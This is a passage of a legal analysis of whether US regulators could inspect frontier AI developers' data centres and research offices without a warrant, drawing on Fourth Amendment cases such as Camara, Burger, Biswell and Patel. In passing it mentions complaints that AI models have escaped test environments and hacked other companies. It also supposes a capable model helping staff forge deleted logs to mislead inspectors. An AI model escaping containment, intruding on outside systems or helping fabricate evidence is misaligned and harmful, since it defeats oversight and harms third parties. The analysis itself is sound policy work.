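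The inspectors return the next day with the warrant, and the site manager can read what they may examine. If they find signs of a large training run that the developer never reported, they can ask for a second warrant to look further. Because there are few developers, the agency could more easily show that its inspection plan is neutral, since visiting all of them every year leaves little room to single one out. But if it visited one company's cluster three times and skipped a competitor's, it would have to explain why.

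The developer may rent the cluster from a cloud company. If the cloud company lets inspectors in, the developer may still be able to object to a search of any locked area that it alone controls. In *Camara*, the building's manager had let the inspectors into the building, but the city did not argue that this allowed them into the tenant's rooms. The agency could avoid this dispute by naming the locked area in the warrant and explaining who uses it.

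### Emergencies and stolen weights

The exception for emergencies is older than the warrant rule for inspections. In *Camara* the Court cited earlier cases on the seizure of spoiled food, compulsory smallpox vaccination and quarantines. Refusing entry does not in itself create an emergency. The Court saw no need for immediate entry in *Camara*, noting that the San Francisco inspectors had made three trips to the building.

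Suppose that, while the agency is waiting for its warrant, it learns that someone inside the data centre is copying the developer's most capable model onto portable drives. Officials would have a strong argument for going in at once, because the thief could be gone before a judge had read the application. The argument would be weaker if the thief were copying the weights over the network and the developer could cut the connection, because a phone call to the developer might then be enough to stop the theft.

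Entering for an emergency would not let officials carry out the inspection that the developer had refused. Under *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), fire investigators generally need a warrant to come back. As Justia explains, the Supreme Court let firefighters seize evidence of the fire's cause that they found while putting it out, and let investigators return without a warrant at daylight after smoke and darkness had forced them to leave. Investigators who already had probable cause to suspect arson needed a criminal warrant to gather more evidence for a prosecution. By the same logic, officials who had stopped the theft could seize the drives but could not stay to read a year of training logs.

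The agency might also fear that the developer will destroy those logs before a judge rules on the dispute. In *Patel*, the Court said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard a hotel register until the hearing. Logs are harder to guard than a paper register because staff can delete them from anywhere. Officials might have to lock staff out of their accounts or copy the logs, and it is unclear how much of this a court would allow without a warrant.

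## Is AI development a closely regulated industry that can be inspected without a warrant?

AI development is probably not a closely regulated industry at present. Courts let officials inspect a few such industries without a warrant, but they look for a history of these inspections or a demanding set of rules written for the industry, and frontier AI has neither. A federal licensing law could supply the rules. The Supreme Court has also said that a dangerous new industry does not need a long history, so AI development could qualify some years after such a law.

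Under the exception for closely regulated industries, the government can penalise an owner for turning away an inspector who has no warrant, so the owner loses the chance to object before a judge.

### Liquor, quarries and junkyards

The exception began with alcohol. In *Colonnade Catering* (1970), where federal agents had broken the lock on a caterer's storeroom, the Supreme Court ruled against the use of force but accepted that Congress could let officials inspect liquor dealers without a warrant. According to the Tenth Circuit in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the justices relied on the history of such inspections. English and colonial laws had allowed them, and in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress taxed liquor and let officials inspect distillers and importers without a warrant. AI development has no comparable history to support warrantless inspection.

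The Court soon stopped requiring such a long history of regulation. In 1972 it allowed warrantless inspections of gun dealers under a federal law only four years old. But in *Barlow's* it rejected the government's argument that almost every employer was closely regulated because almost all must follow federal rules on wages and hours. The Court described the liquor and gun cases as responses to "relatively unique circumstances".

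In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the president of a stone quarry company refused to let a federal mine inspector check, without a warrant, whether the company had fixed earlier violations. The Supreme Court sided with the government. The mine safety law required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, without advance notice, and inspectors checked the mines against published standards. Mine operators therefore knew that inspectors would come, how often, and what they would look for.

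Inspectors could not force their way into a mine. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, and the operator could raise any special privacy concerns there. According to Justia, the regulations still allowed civil penalties for denying entry, and the government had assessed one of $1,000 in this case.

The quarry operator also argued that quarries had no long tradition of regulation, since federal rules had covered them only from 1966. The Court replied that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation matter most. It said the length of regulation is often an important factor, but if it were the only one, the government could never search a new industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, however great the danger and however careful the inspection programme. This passage is the best authority for warrantless inspections of AI developers, though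 it carries less weight than a ruling because no nuclear company was before the Court.

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). In November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law that let them inspect vehicle dismantlers during business hours without a warrant. They asked for his licence and his log of vehicles and parts, but he had neither. They copied identification numbers from vehicles in the yard, found that some were stolen, and arrested him.

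The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It first asked whether vehicle dismantling was closely regulated. The rules had to be comprehensive enough that an owner "cannot help but be aware" that periodic inspections will follow. Dismantlers had to register, pay a fee, keep the log and display their registration number, or risk criminal penalties. The inspection clause was only three years old when the police arrived, but the Court regarded the trade as a new branch of the junk business, which New York City had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years. It also pointed to similar laws in most other states.

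An industry that passes this first step has a reduced expectation of privacy, but a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if it also meets three criteria:

- The rules that the inspection enforces must serve a "substantial" government interest.
- The warrantless inspections must be "necessary to further [the] regulatory scheme".
- The inspection programme must provide "a constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant" through "the certainty and regularity of its application".

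To meet the last criterion, the statute must do what a warrant does, which is to tell the owner that the search is lawful and has a properly defined scope, and to limit the inspectors' discretion as to time, place and scope. The New York law met all three criteria. Car theft was a serious problem, and junkyards provided the main market for stolen cars and parts. Stolen parts passed through the yards quickly, so inspectors needed to arrive unannounced. They could come only during business hours and could examine only the log and the vehicles and parts that had to be recorded in it.

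New York's highest court had objected that the law's real purpose was to let the police look for crime. The Supreme Court replied that a state may address a problem through both regulation and criminal law, and that police officers could carry out the inspections. An AI inspection law would therefore not fail merely because inspectors might uncover a crime.

### What appeals courts have done since 2015

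In *Patel*, the Supreme Court called the exception for closely regulated industries narrow and refused to add hotels to its list of four. Lower courts have continued to add industries. The Ninth Circuit's *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021) lists post-*Patel* rulings on commercial trucking, dump trucks, dealers in precious metals and gambling machines. Before *Patel*, the Ninth Circuit had treated commercial fishing, home day care, veterinary drugs and the transport of hazardous materials, among others, as closely regulated.

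Killgore ran a massage business in California. He alleged that city officials entered it three times in February 2018 without consent or a court order and searched areas closed to the public. The court held that the industry was closely regulated. California had licensed massage businesses in some form for more than 40 years, a state court had reached the same conclusion in 1985, and Killgore's city permit imposed 16 conditions, from opening hours to advertising. The court found the *Burger* criteria easily satisfied, reasoning that prostitution and human trafficking were serious concerns and that a business could hide violations before an inspector returned with a warrant. The permit required Killgore to allow two inspections a year. The city carried out more, but the court read two as a minimum.

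In *Joseph Zadeh v. Mari Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about a profession with far more rules, finding that medicine as a whole was not closely regulated. Investigators from the Texas Medical Board had arrived at Zadeh's office with federal drug agents and demanded the immediate handover of 16 patients' records. His assistant testified that they threatened his licence. The court considered four factors: the history of warrantless searches in the industry, the extent of the regulation, whether other states had similar schemes, and the threat to public welfare if the industry were unregulated. Medicine was extensively regulated and required a licence, but it had no entrenched history of warrantless searches, and patients' records are sensitive.

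The judges then assumed that clinics treating chronic pain, where doctors prescribe controlled drugs, might be closely regulated. They still found the search unconstitutional, because nothing in Texas law limited how the board chose which clinics to inspect. Licensing and danger are therefore not enough to justify inspecting an industry without a warrant if officials can choose their targets freely.

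In *Mexican Gulf Fishing v. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit considered a federal rule that required charter fishing boats to carry equipment that continuously sent their location to the government. The trial judge had relied on earlier rulings that commercial fishing was closely regulated. The appeals court objected that charter boats, which take small groups on trips, were a different business and caught only about 0.2% of the fish taken in the Gulf of Mexico each year. It warned that courts must not define an industry too broadly when applying a narrow exception. According to the law firm Liskow, the judges had "serious concerns" that the tracking rule violated the Fourth Amendment, but they did not decide the point. The Commerce Department, which wrote the rule, would also regulate AI developers under all three of the main bills in Congress. A requirement that AI chips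 continuously report their activity to the department would invite the same objection.

*Johnson v. Smith* is the most useful of these cases for AI because the court explained how to treat a new industry. Scott Johnson trained other people's bird dogs at his home in Kansas. State law required him to have a licence and treated accepting it as consent to unannounced inspections. The Tenth Circuit adopted the four factors from *Zadeh* and found that, on the limited information available early in the case, kennels like Johnson's did not appear to be closely regulated. Kansas had detailed rules on housing, feeding and veterinary care, which counted in the state's favour. But the state had inspected boarding and training kennels for only 33 years, and the court counted only nine states that allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections of such kennels for reasons other than a first licence or a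 complaint. It sent the case back to the trial court.

After a trial in May 2025, Judge Kathryn Vratil of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in *Johnson v. Smith* (2025) that the kennels were not closely regulated and that the inspections would have failed *Burger* even if the kennels had been. Kansas had conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous. Since gaining the power to seek administrative warrants in 2012, it had never applied for one for a routine inspection, although officials could get one in 15 minutes or less. Vratil permanently barred the surprise routine inspections but left Kansas free to inspect in response to complaints, with a warrant or with genuine consent. The state's agriculture department said it was abiding by the injunction, according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*.

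Governments have had more success in other recent cases. The Ninth Circuit's nonprecedential ruling in *Vondra v. City of Billings* (2025) held that massage is closely regulated in Montana too. It let the city inspect commercial premises during working hours, but blocked a clause allowing searches for violations of "any law" and inspections of therapists who work alone from home.

In June 2026 a mid-level New York appeals court lifted an injunction against warrantless inspections of hemp shops, according to CounterPunch's *New York Appeals Court Opens Door to Renewed Hemp Shop Raids* (2026). The judges applied the three *Burger* criteria and found that the cannabis law and its regulations together defined the inspections well enough, even though New York had legalised marijuana only in 2021 and introduced the hemp rules in 2023. This is the most encouraging ruling for inspecting a newly regulated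 industry without a warrant. But cannabis went from prohibition to regulation, so people entering the legal trade had good reason to expect officials to watch them.

New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). A state AI inspection programme could therefore face a stricter test than a federal one, although the hemp ruling suggests New York courts still allow some warrantless inspections.

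### Would frontier AI qualify?

A developer's strongest argument against warrantless inspection would be historical. No US agency has a record of inspecting AI developers without a warrant, and CAISI tests models only with the developer's agreement. The Supreme Court upheld New York's junkyard inspection law partly because vehicle dismantling was a branch of older trades that had long been regulated. That reasoning is hard to apply to frontier developers, which grew out of software companies and research groups with no tradition of surprise government visits.

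The government would answer with the nuclear passage in *Dewey*. The Tenth Circuit has since read it to mean that a new industry posing a substantial new threat could be closely regulated without any history of its own. But nuclear power is an imperfect comparison, because Congress allowed private companies to run reactors only under a federal licence. Unlike frontier AI, that industry never had a period of unsupervised growth. Vratil also asked whether kennels were new when Kansas began to regulate them in 1991, not whether the business was growing in 2025. On her approach, Congress would have a stronger new-industry argument if it regulated AI soon than if it waited fifteen years.

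The present rules would do little to show that AI development is closely regulated. Developers must obey the general laws on tax, employment and consumer protection that apply to any company, and the Supreme Court has held that rules like these do not make an industry closely regulated. A licensing law with its own standards for testing, security and incident reports would help the government more, because it would apply to only a handful of companies. In the kennel case, rules aimed at a small group of businesses weighed in the state's favour, even though the state lost.

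State AI laws are multiplying, but they rely mainly on disclosure and, in Illinois from 2028, on outside audits. When courts compare jurisdictions, they look for inspection powers, not just regulation. In *Johnson*, thirty-four states regulated pet businesses of some kind, but this did not help Kansas because so few allowed surprise visits to boarding and training kennels. For AI, a federal statute may matter more than the number of states, since the Tenth Circuit said an industry is more likely to count as closely regulated if either the federal government or the great majority of states have similar inspection regimes.

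The government's best argument is that AI development is dangerous. The Tenth Circuit explained that danger is relevant to privacy because people who engage in dangerous activities can expect more intrusive supervision. Members of Congress already complain that models have escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and several frontier developers have themselves called for outside evaluators. Developers who warn the public about their own technology would have trouble claiming they never expected officials to take an interest. They could fairly reply that inviting an evaluator on agreed terms is different from expecting an inspector without a warrant.

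Courts disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated. According to the Tenth Circuit's survey, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it. Developers would argue that most uses of their models are harmless and that the worst harms are predictions about future systems, whereas mines already endanger the people working in them. But *Dewey* suggests that judges would give weight to Congress's view, because the Supreme Court presumed that Congress had found quarrying dangerous when it included quarries in a law aimed at dangerous work. Detailed findings in an AI statute, backed by incident reports and test results, would make it much easier to persuade a court that AI development is dangerous.

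Banks, hospitals and game studios all develop AI, so treating "AI development" as the industry would extend the exception to much of the economy, which the Court refused to allow in *Barlow's* and *Patel*. A law limited to companies above a high threshold of computing power or spending would avoid most of this problem, and the Fifth Circuit's insistence on defining industries narrowly would then help the government. But the training of frontier models is newer than software or AI research in general and has even less regulatory history. The narrower definition would also cover only part of a company such as Google, which runs many businesses that are not closely regulated.

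### Can a statute create the industry it needs?

If Congress passed a law that licensed frontier developers and authorised warrantless inspections, the government could argue that the law itself made the industry closely regulated, because every developer would know inspectors were coming and could not reasonably expect privacy. The objection is that Congress could use the same reasoning to remove the warrant requirement for any business by announcing the searches in advance.

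Courts have mostly accepted this objection. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said that Los Angeles "wisely refrains" from arguing that the hotel ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit took this to mean that judges must ignore the inspection clause when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated, since the clause would otherwise justify itself. It also quoted the Third Circuit, which in 2016 doubted that the government could lower a business's expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections", particularly in an industry much older than the law.

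The government has two good replies. First, the rule against self-justification applies only to the inspection clause, so a court could still consider the law's licensing requirement, safety standards, record-keeping duty and penalties. In *Burger* the Court relied heavily on similar provisions in the same statute that authorised the inspections. Second, any danger the industry poses exists whether or not Congress passes a law, although Congress can collect the evidence of it.

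Neither reply fully solves the problem. Junkyards and quarries belonged to older trades that officials already inspected, and the Tenth Circuit said that extensive rules are enough only if they also make clear that owners will face unannounced inspections. Rules on testing and record-keeping may not make that clear without the inspection clause. In *Killgore*, the Ninth Circuit was less strict and counted the city's power to inspect among the reasons massage businesses could expect little privacy.

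Ten years of inspecting AI developers under warrants or with their consent would make visits routine, but it would not create the history of *warrantless* inspections that the Tenth Circuit looks for. An agency could build that history only by inspecting without warrants while it was unclear whether that was legal. The first developer to refuse might bring a test case before any such history existed.

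### Could inspectors manage with warrants?

Even if a court agreed that frontier AI was closely regulated, the government would still have to meet the *Burger* criteria. A substantial interest should be easy to show if the government explains how supervising developers would reduce the harm. In the kennel case, concern for animals was not enough without evidence that kennels were a significant source of the problem. Carefully drafted rules could provide the required substitute for a warrant by specifying when and how often inspectors may come and what they may examine.

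Necessity would be much harder to show. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress on this point in *Dewey*, but in *Barlow's* and *Patel* it expected the government to show that warrants would not work. The Tenth Circuit wants evidence from practice. The need for surprise is not enough to show necessity, because an agency can often get a warrant without warning the company. The small number of frontier developers helps show that they all know the rules, but it also means the agency would need few warrants.

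Other courts have rejected warrantless inspections on these grounds. The Sixth Circuit held in 2018 that precious-metal dealers were closely regulated, but that officials did not need warrantless access to all their books, because only one dealer had refused a request in three years. The Third Circuit reached a similar conclusion about the records that producers of sexually explicit films must keep. FBI agents had testified that a producer probably could not assemble the records at short notice, and a third of the inspections had been announced in advance, with no reports of fabrication.

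How well this reasoning fits AI depends on what inspectors want to see. A developer cannot hide 50,000 chips or rebuild its security system in the hour it takes to get a warrant, just as a kennel owner cannot fix a leaking roof in that time. But staff could delete a log in seconds, and a capable model might help them forge a convincing replacement. For such evidence, frontier AI looks more like the junkyard, where stolen parts could disappear before an inspector came back. The government would have a stronger case if it asked for warrantless access only to evidence that a developer could quickly destroy.

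The need for frequent inspections is another argument for allowing them without a warrant. In the gun dealer case, the Court said that if inspections had to be frequent, unannounced and flexible, a warrant would add very little protection. An evaluator who works in a developer's office every day is an extreme example of frequent inspection. A judge might accept that a daily warrant would be pointless, but might also think that a permanent official presence intrudes far more than an inspection, and ask for more justification. The inspections that the Supreme Court upheld at the gun dealer's shop, the quarry and the junkyard did not involve a permanent presence.

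### Data centres and research offices

A court could accept warrantless inspections of data centres but reject them for research offices, because data centres are more like the places in the older cases. Inspectors would look at machines, compare them with an inventory and read records that the law required the operator to keep, much as the police did in the junkyard. In *Barlow's*, the Court described the exception as an owner's lack of privacy over the "stock" of a closely regulated enterprise, and chips fit that description better than an engineer's notes.

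A research office also contains unpublished ideas, private messages and legal advice. The Fifth Circuit considered the sensitivity of patients' records when it decided that doctors were not closely regulated, and judges might see research that cost a company billions of dollars as similarly sensitive. Inspectors would also find it hard to look only at the records a licensing law covered, because researchers discuss safety, products and personal matters in the same channels. If staff work from home, a court could readily block a clause that let inspectors into their private rooms, as happened in *Vondra*.

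Data centres are harder to fit within the closely regulated industry exception, because the operator may not be a frontier developer. A cloud company that rents space to a developer, a hospital and a bank could argue that it belongs to the ordinary hosting business, which is not closely regulated. The best answer comes from the Eighth Circuit, which let Missouri officials stop a rancher's dump truck under rules for commercial trucks. The rancher hauled nothing for hire, but the court reasoned that his truck was still subject to many of those rules. A statute that imposed its own duties on every site with a large training cluster would put the cloud company in a similar position. The hospital's servers would remain outside the exception.

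### How likely is the exception to apply?

The argument that AI development is a closely regulated industry that can be inspected without a warrant would almost certainly fail today. Congress has not authorised warrantless inspections of AI developers, and without such a statute no court would consider the *Burger* criteria.

In the first few years after a licensing law, the government would probably lose if it relied on the closely regulated industry exception alone. It could cite *Dewey* on new industries and any congressional findings of danger, but it would have no history of regulation, few parallel inspection laws and little evidence that warrants had failed. A limited power to inspect large training clusters on a fixed schedule would have the best chance of being upheld.

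After perhaps a decade under a licensing law, with regular inspections and recorded findings, the odds that a court would allow warrantless inspections of data centres might be about even. A serious AI accident, or proof that a developer had destroyed evidence while an agency waited for a warrant, could raise those odds substantially. The government would probably still need a warrant to inspect research offices if the company refused entry, and it is doubtful that a court would allow a permanent evaluator under the closely regulated industry exception.

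The result may also depend on where the building is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, where the Ninth Circuit has applied the exception broadly. A dispute over a data centre in Texas would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has been sceptical of the exception. Until the Supreme Court ruled on the question, inspectors might need a warrant to enter a developer's property in one state but not in another.

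## Does accepting a licence count as consent to inspection?

Accepting a licence probably does not by itself count as consent to a search. The Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections of some licensed businesses, but mainly because a valid statute authorised them and the owners could expect little privacy. A licence condition can still help the government, because the Court has said that officials may usually make reasonable safety inspections a condition of a permit.

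### What makes consent valid

The leading case on voluntary consent is *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). A police officer stopped a car with a burnt-out headlight and asked a passenger, who said his brother owned the car, whether he could search it. The passenger agreed, and the police found stolen cheques. The Supreme Court held that consent is valid if it is voluntary in all the circumstances, including the person's age and education and how officials behaved. Officials need not tell people that they may refuse, although a person's knowledge of that right is evidence that the consent was voluntary. A frontier developer with a large legal department would find it hard to argue that it misunderstood a polite request for access.

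Consent isn't voluntary if someone gives way to an official who claims a right to enter. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), an officer told a suspect's grandmother, at her home, that he had a search warrant. She let the officers in, and they found a rifle. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of the warrant. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, because an officer who claims to have a warrant is in effect telling the occupant that she has no right to resist. If an inspector told a data centre manager "the law says you have to let me in" and the manager opened the door, the government could not call that consent.

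Under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), consent lets officials search only what a reasonable person would have understood it to cover. The Court let police open a paper bag on the floor of a car after the driver had agreed to a search for drugs. It thought, however, that consent to search a car boot would probably not let them break open a locked briefcase inside it. Similarly, a developer that agrees to show inspectors a data hall has probably not agreed to let them decrypt its researchers' messages.

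The person who consents must have authority over the place. *Stoner v. California* (1964) held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. Officials may rely on someone who reasonably appears to have authority, even if that person turns out not to have it, but few would think a receptionist could consent to a search of a developer's weight storage. Lower courts generally let people withdraw consent before a search is over, if they do so clearly.

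### A gun dealer and a Navy contractor

The best authority for treating a licence as consent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A federal Treasury agent and a city policeman visited Biswell, a pawnshop operator with a federal licence to deal in sporting weapons, and the agent asked to inspect a locked storeroom. When Biswell asked whether he had a warrant, the agent said no but showed him the section of the Gun Control Act that authorised inspections. Biswell read it and said, "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay." Inside, the agent found two sawn-off rifles that Biswell was not licensed to have.

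The Supreme Court upheld the search, reasoning that a dealer who enters a pervasively regulated business and accepts a federal licence does so "with the knowledge" that his records and stock will be subject to effective inspection. The government also sent every licensed dealer an annual compilation of the rules, which described the inspectors' powers, so dealers knew the purpose and limits of an inspection. According to Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school texts, the Sixth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits have applied the same reasoning to inspections under the federal food and drug law.

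A government lawyer would also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zap v. United States* (1946). Zap did experimental work for the Navy under contracts that let the government inspect his accounts and records. FBI agents audited his books at his place of business, and his bookkeeper gave them a cancelled cheque on request, which prosecutors used to convict him of defrauding the government. The Court held that he had voluntarily given up any privacy in business documents related to the contracts when he agreed to inspection "in order to obtain the Government's business". The Court vacated the conviction in 1947, but in *Schneckloth* it still cited the decision as authority on consent.

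*Zap* involved real consent, but the facts were favourable to the government. The agents came during regular hours, Zap's staff cooperated fully, and nobody used or threatened force. The government was also Zap's customer. A company that dislikes the terms of a Navy contract can sell its services to someone else, but it has to leave the business to avoid the terms of a compulsory licence.

Congress still gives agencies this kind of power over some contractors. Under the U.S. Code's *Examination of facilities and records of contractor*, an agency may inspect a contractor's plant and audit its records, including computer data, if the contract's price can depend on the contractor's costs or hours. The law could cover a developer that builds a custom model for the Pentagon and is reimbursed for its costs, but it does not list ordinary fixed-price chatbot subscriptions among the contracts it covers.

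Courts also read contractors' agreements narrowly. Merck, a drug company, sold medicines to the government at fixed prices under contracts that gave federal auditors access to records directly pertaining to those contracts. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court did not let the auditors examine Merck's general spending on research, marketing and distribution, except where Merck had allocated those costs to the contracts. A developer could cite the case to argue that agreeing to inspection of one government project was not consent to inspection of the rest of its research.

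### Did *Biswell* turn on consent?

*Biswell* is the main precedent for consent by licence, but the U.S. Supreme Court expressly did not rely on consent in that case. The Tenth Circuit had ruled for Biswell, reasoning that under *Bumper* he had only given way to the agent's claim of authority. The Supreme Court said that when an inspection system is carefully limited in time, place and scope, the legality of a search depends "not on consent but on the authority of a valid statute". It compared Biswell to a householder who steps aside for officers with a valid warrant. Biswell's consent was unnecessary because the agent had the right to come in.

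On this reading, a licence matters because it gives the holder notice of what to expect. This lowers the holder's reasonable expectation of privacy and, together with heavy regulation and a properly limited statute, helps make an inspection reasonable. The Court has treated *Biswell* this way ever since, including in *Burger*. In *Barlow's*, it described people who enter heavily regulated trades as having chosen to accept government regulation, but it used that choice to explain why they had little expectation of privacy and did not treat it as a waiver of the Fourth Amendment.

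If accepting a licence were consent, officials could search any business whose licence allowed it, including doctors' and lawyers' offices, and courts would not need to ask whether a trade was closely regulated. But the Fifth Circuit did ask this in *Zadeh*, and found that doctors were not closely regulated. In the kennel case, Kansas law treated accepting a licence as consent to inspection, and the federal court still barred surprise routine visits.

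The Supreme Court has also avoided relying on consent in other search cases. In *United States v. Knights* (2001), a probationer had signed a form accepting searches at any time, and in *Samson v. California* (2006), state law required parolees to agree to them. The Court upheld both searches as reasonable and declined to decide whether the men had consented. A developer could argue that courts should be at least as cautious about finding consent from a company that nobody has accused of anything as the Court was with convicted offenders. Even if a court accepted that argument, it might still uphold an AI inspection as reasonable, because the Court found reasonableness sufficient in both cases.

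So under *Biswell*, consent adds little to the authority the government would already have under the statute. Inspectors can enter without the developer's agreement if the statute is valid and properly limited. If it is invalid, a developer that lets them in because of it looks much more like the grandmother in *Bumper*.

### When the government asks for a right in return for a licence

Another obstacle is the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which limits when the government can require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. In *Frost & Frost Trucking v. Railroad Commission of California* (1926), California let a private trucking company use public roads for hire only if it accepted the regulations for carriers serving the general public. The Supreme Court assumed that the state could keep the company off the roads, but held that it could not use that power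 to make the company give up a constitutional right. It warned that a government could otherwise demand the surrender of every right, until the Constitution's guarantees were "manipulated out of existence". Courts no longer give businesses the economic freedoms that *Frost* protected, but they still apply its principle to other rights.

Federal appeals courts have used similar reasoning to reject consent forms. In *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), New York racetrack workers had to sign a consent to searches to get a licence. The Second Circuit refused to treat their signatures as valid consent to searches of their dormitory rooms, and said that courts may find coercion where someone has to choose between a job and a constitutional right. In *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit struck down a requirement that welfare applicants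 agree to drug tests. The form Luis Lebron signed did not make the tests lawful, because the state required every applicant to sign it.

To defend inspection as a licence condition, the government can cite *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let New York end a mother's welfare payments because she refused to let a caseworker visit her home. The Court doubted that the visit was a search and thought it reasonable in any case, partly because the state gave advance notice and did not prosecute people for refusing. The case suggests that the government may make access a condition of a benefit if the access is modest and the only penalty for refusing is losing the benefit. But inspecting a data centre is clearly a search, and losing the right to train models could destroy a company.

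The Supreme Court has worked out the most detailed tests for such exchanges in disputes over building permits:

- *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) requires a connection. The commission would let the Nollans replace their beach bungalow with a larger house only if they let the public walk along their beach. It was worried that the house would block the view of the sea from the road, and the Court saw no link between that problem and people walking along the sand behind the house.
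- *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) also requires proportion. An Oregon city wanted the owner of a plumbing store to give up land for a public greenway and a cycle path before she could enlarge the store. The Court said that the city had to make some individual finding that its demands were roughly proportional to the effects of the expansion.
- *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) applied the same tests where the government refuses a permit because the applicant rejects the condition, and where it asks for money instead of land.
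- *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) applied them to conditions that a legislature imposes. A Californian had to pay a traffic fee of $23,420 to put a manufactured home on his land. The Court left open whether a fee set for a whole class of projects needs the same individual findings as a condition negotiated with one owner.

*Sheetz* makes it harder for the government to argue that a licence condition is safe from challenge because Congress wrote it. But all four cases concern the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Court has called their connection and proportion tests a special version of the unconstitutional conditions rule, and hasn't said that they decide whether someone has waived Fourth Amendment rights. Judges considering an AI licence might use them as a guide to what is reasonable, but could instead apply *Burger*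 directly or ask whether the consent was voluntary.

### Drivers who refuse a blood test

*Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) comes closest to answering this question. Every US state has an implied-consent law, under which people who drive on public roads agree to an alcohol test if police arrest them for drunk driving. Drivers who refused traditionally lost their licence, but North Dakota and Minnesota had made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court held that police could require a breath test without a warrant, because it reveals little and barely intrudes on the body, but not a blood test. It also rejected North Dakota's argument that drivers had consented to blood tests in advance.

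The Court said it did not mean to cast doubt on its earlier decisions approving implied-consent laws with civil penalties. But it said there had to be a limit to what people accept by deciding to drive, and that a criminal penalty for refusing a blood test went beyond it. Three years later, in *Mitchell v. Wisconsin* (2019), four justices wrote that the Court's decisions had never treated these laws as creating actual consent to every search they authorise.

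One of the three drivers in *Birchfield*, Steve Beylund, agreed to a blood test after an officer told him that the law required it. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a state court to decide whether he had really consented, given that the officer's statement was partly wrong. A developer that admits inspectors because its licence makes refusal a crime could likewise argue that it did not really consent if a court later strikes down the penalty.

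Developers could rely on *Birchfield* only in part. The Court gave great weight to the fact that a blood test pierces the skin, and an inspector who counts chips in a data hall intrudes much less. The law also protects the privacy of businesses less than that of people's bodies. The government's best argument would be that an ordinary inspection is more like a breath test, which is reasonable without consent, but that argument would again rest on reasonableness rather than on consent.

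### Why a licence helps against a claim for compensation

A developer might object that inspectors who use its building have taken its property, which is a separate complaint from having been searched. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) strengthened this objection. California required farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the rule took the growers' right to exclude people from their land, even though the organisers came for only part of the day. A state that takes property in this way must pay for it.

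The dissenting justices feared the decision would threaten ordinary government inspections, and the majority replied that it would not. Officials may enter when long-standing law allows it, for example to make an arrest, and the government may require access in return for a permit, licence or registration if the condition meets the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests. The Court said that reasonable health and safety inspections should have little difficulty passing, and listed federal laws on pesticides, drugs and nuclear material as examples. California's rule failed because letting in union organisers was unrelated to any benefit the farms received or any danger they posed to the public.

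This is the most useful statement in the case law for Congress if it wants to attach inspections to an AI licence. It makes a takings claim against a limited safety inspection unlikely to succeed. But the Court was deciding whether the government has to pay for access, not whether inspectors need a warrant, so a developer that loses a takings claim could still object under the Fourth Amendment.

The government would also have to show that a licence to develop AI is a benefit. In *Nollan*, the Court denied that permission to build on one's own land was a government benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government could not demand part of a raisin crop in return for letting farmers sell the rest. The Court rejected the government's comparison to an earlier case, in which pesticide makers gave up trade secrets in return for registration, writing that "Raisins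 are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Much would therefore depend on whether judges thought a frontier model was more like a dangerous pesticide or an ordinary product such as raisins. Evidence that models have broken into outside systems would help the government argue that they are dangerous.

If training or releasing a model is protected speech, the government would find it harder to argue that a licence is a favour it can grant in exchange for access. Mark and Scher (2025) studied the legal risks of AI approval laws in *Governing AI R&D*, and they think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect courts to allow licensing of releases if the procedure has enough safeguards. They recommend that regulators say clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Doing so would also help show what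 the developer gets in return for admitting inspectors.

### The MONITOR Act and a public charter

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, the private auditors that some bills would license, would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. They mention neither a right of entry nor a consent clause in it.

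*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation and argues that a law should require them at every company.

Accepting a licence is easier to defend as a real choice if the licence is needed only to release a model, not to operate at all. A developer that refused the conditions could still keep the model in-house, sell its older ones and continue its research. But a licence that covers only releases is also a weaker basis for inspecting research offices, because a developer could object that inspectors have no right to examine a model it doesn't plan to release. The SAFE AI Act would make it easier to justify inspecting internal work, because it would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

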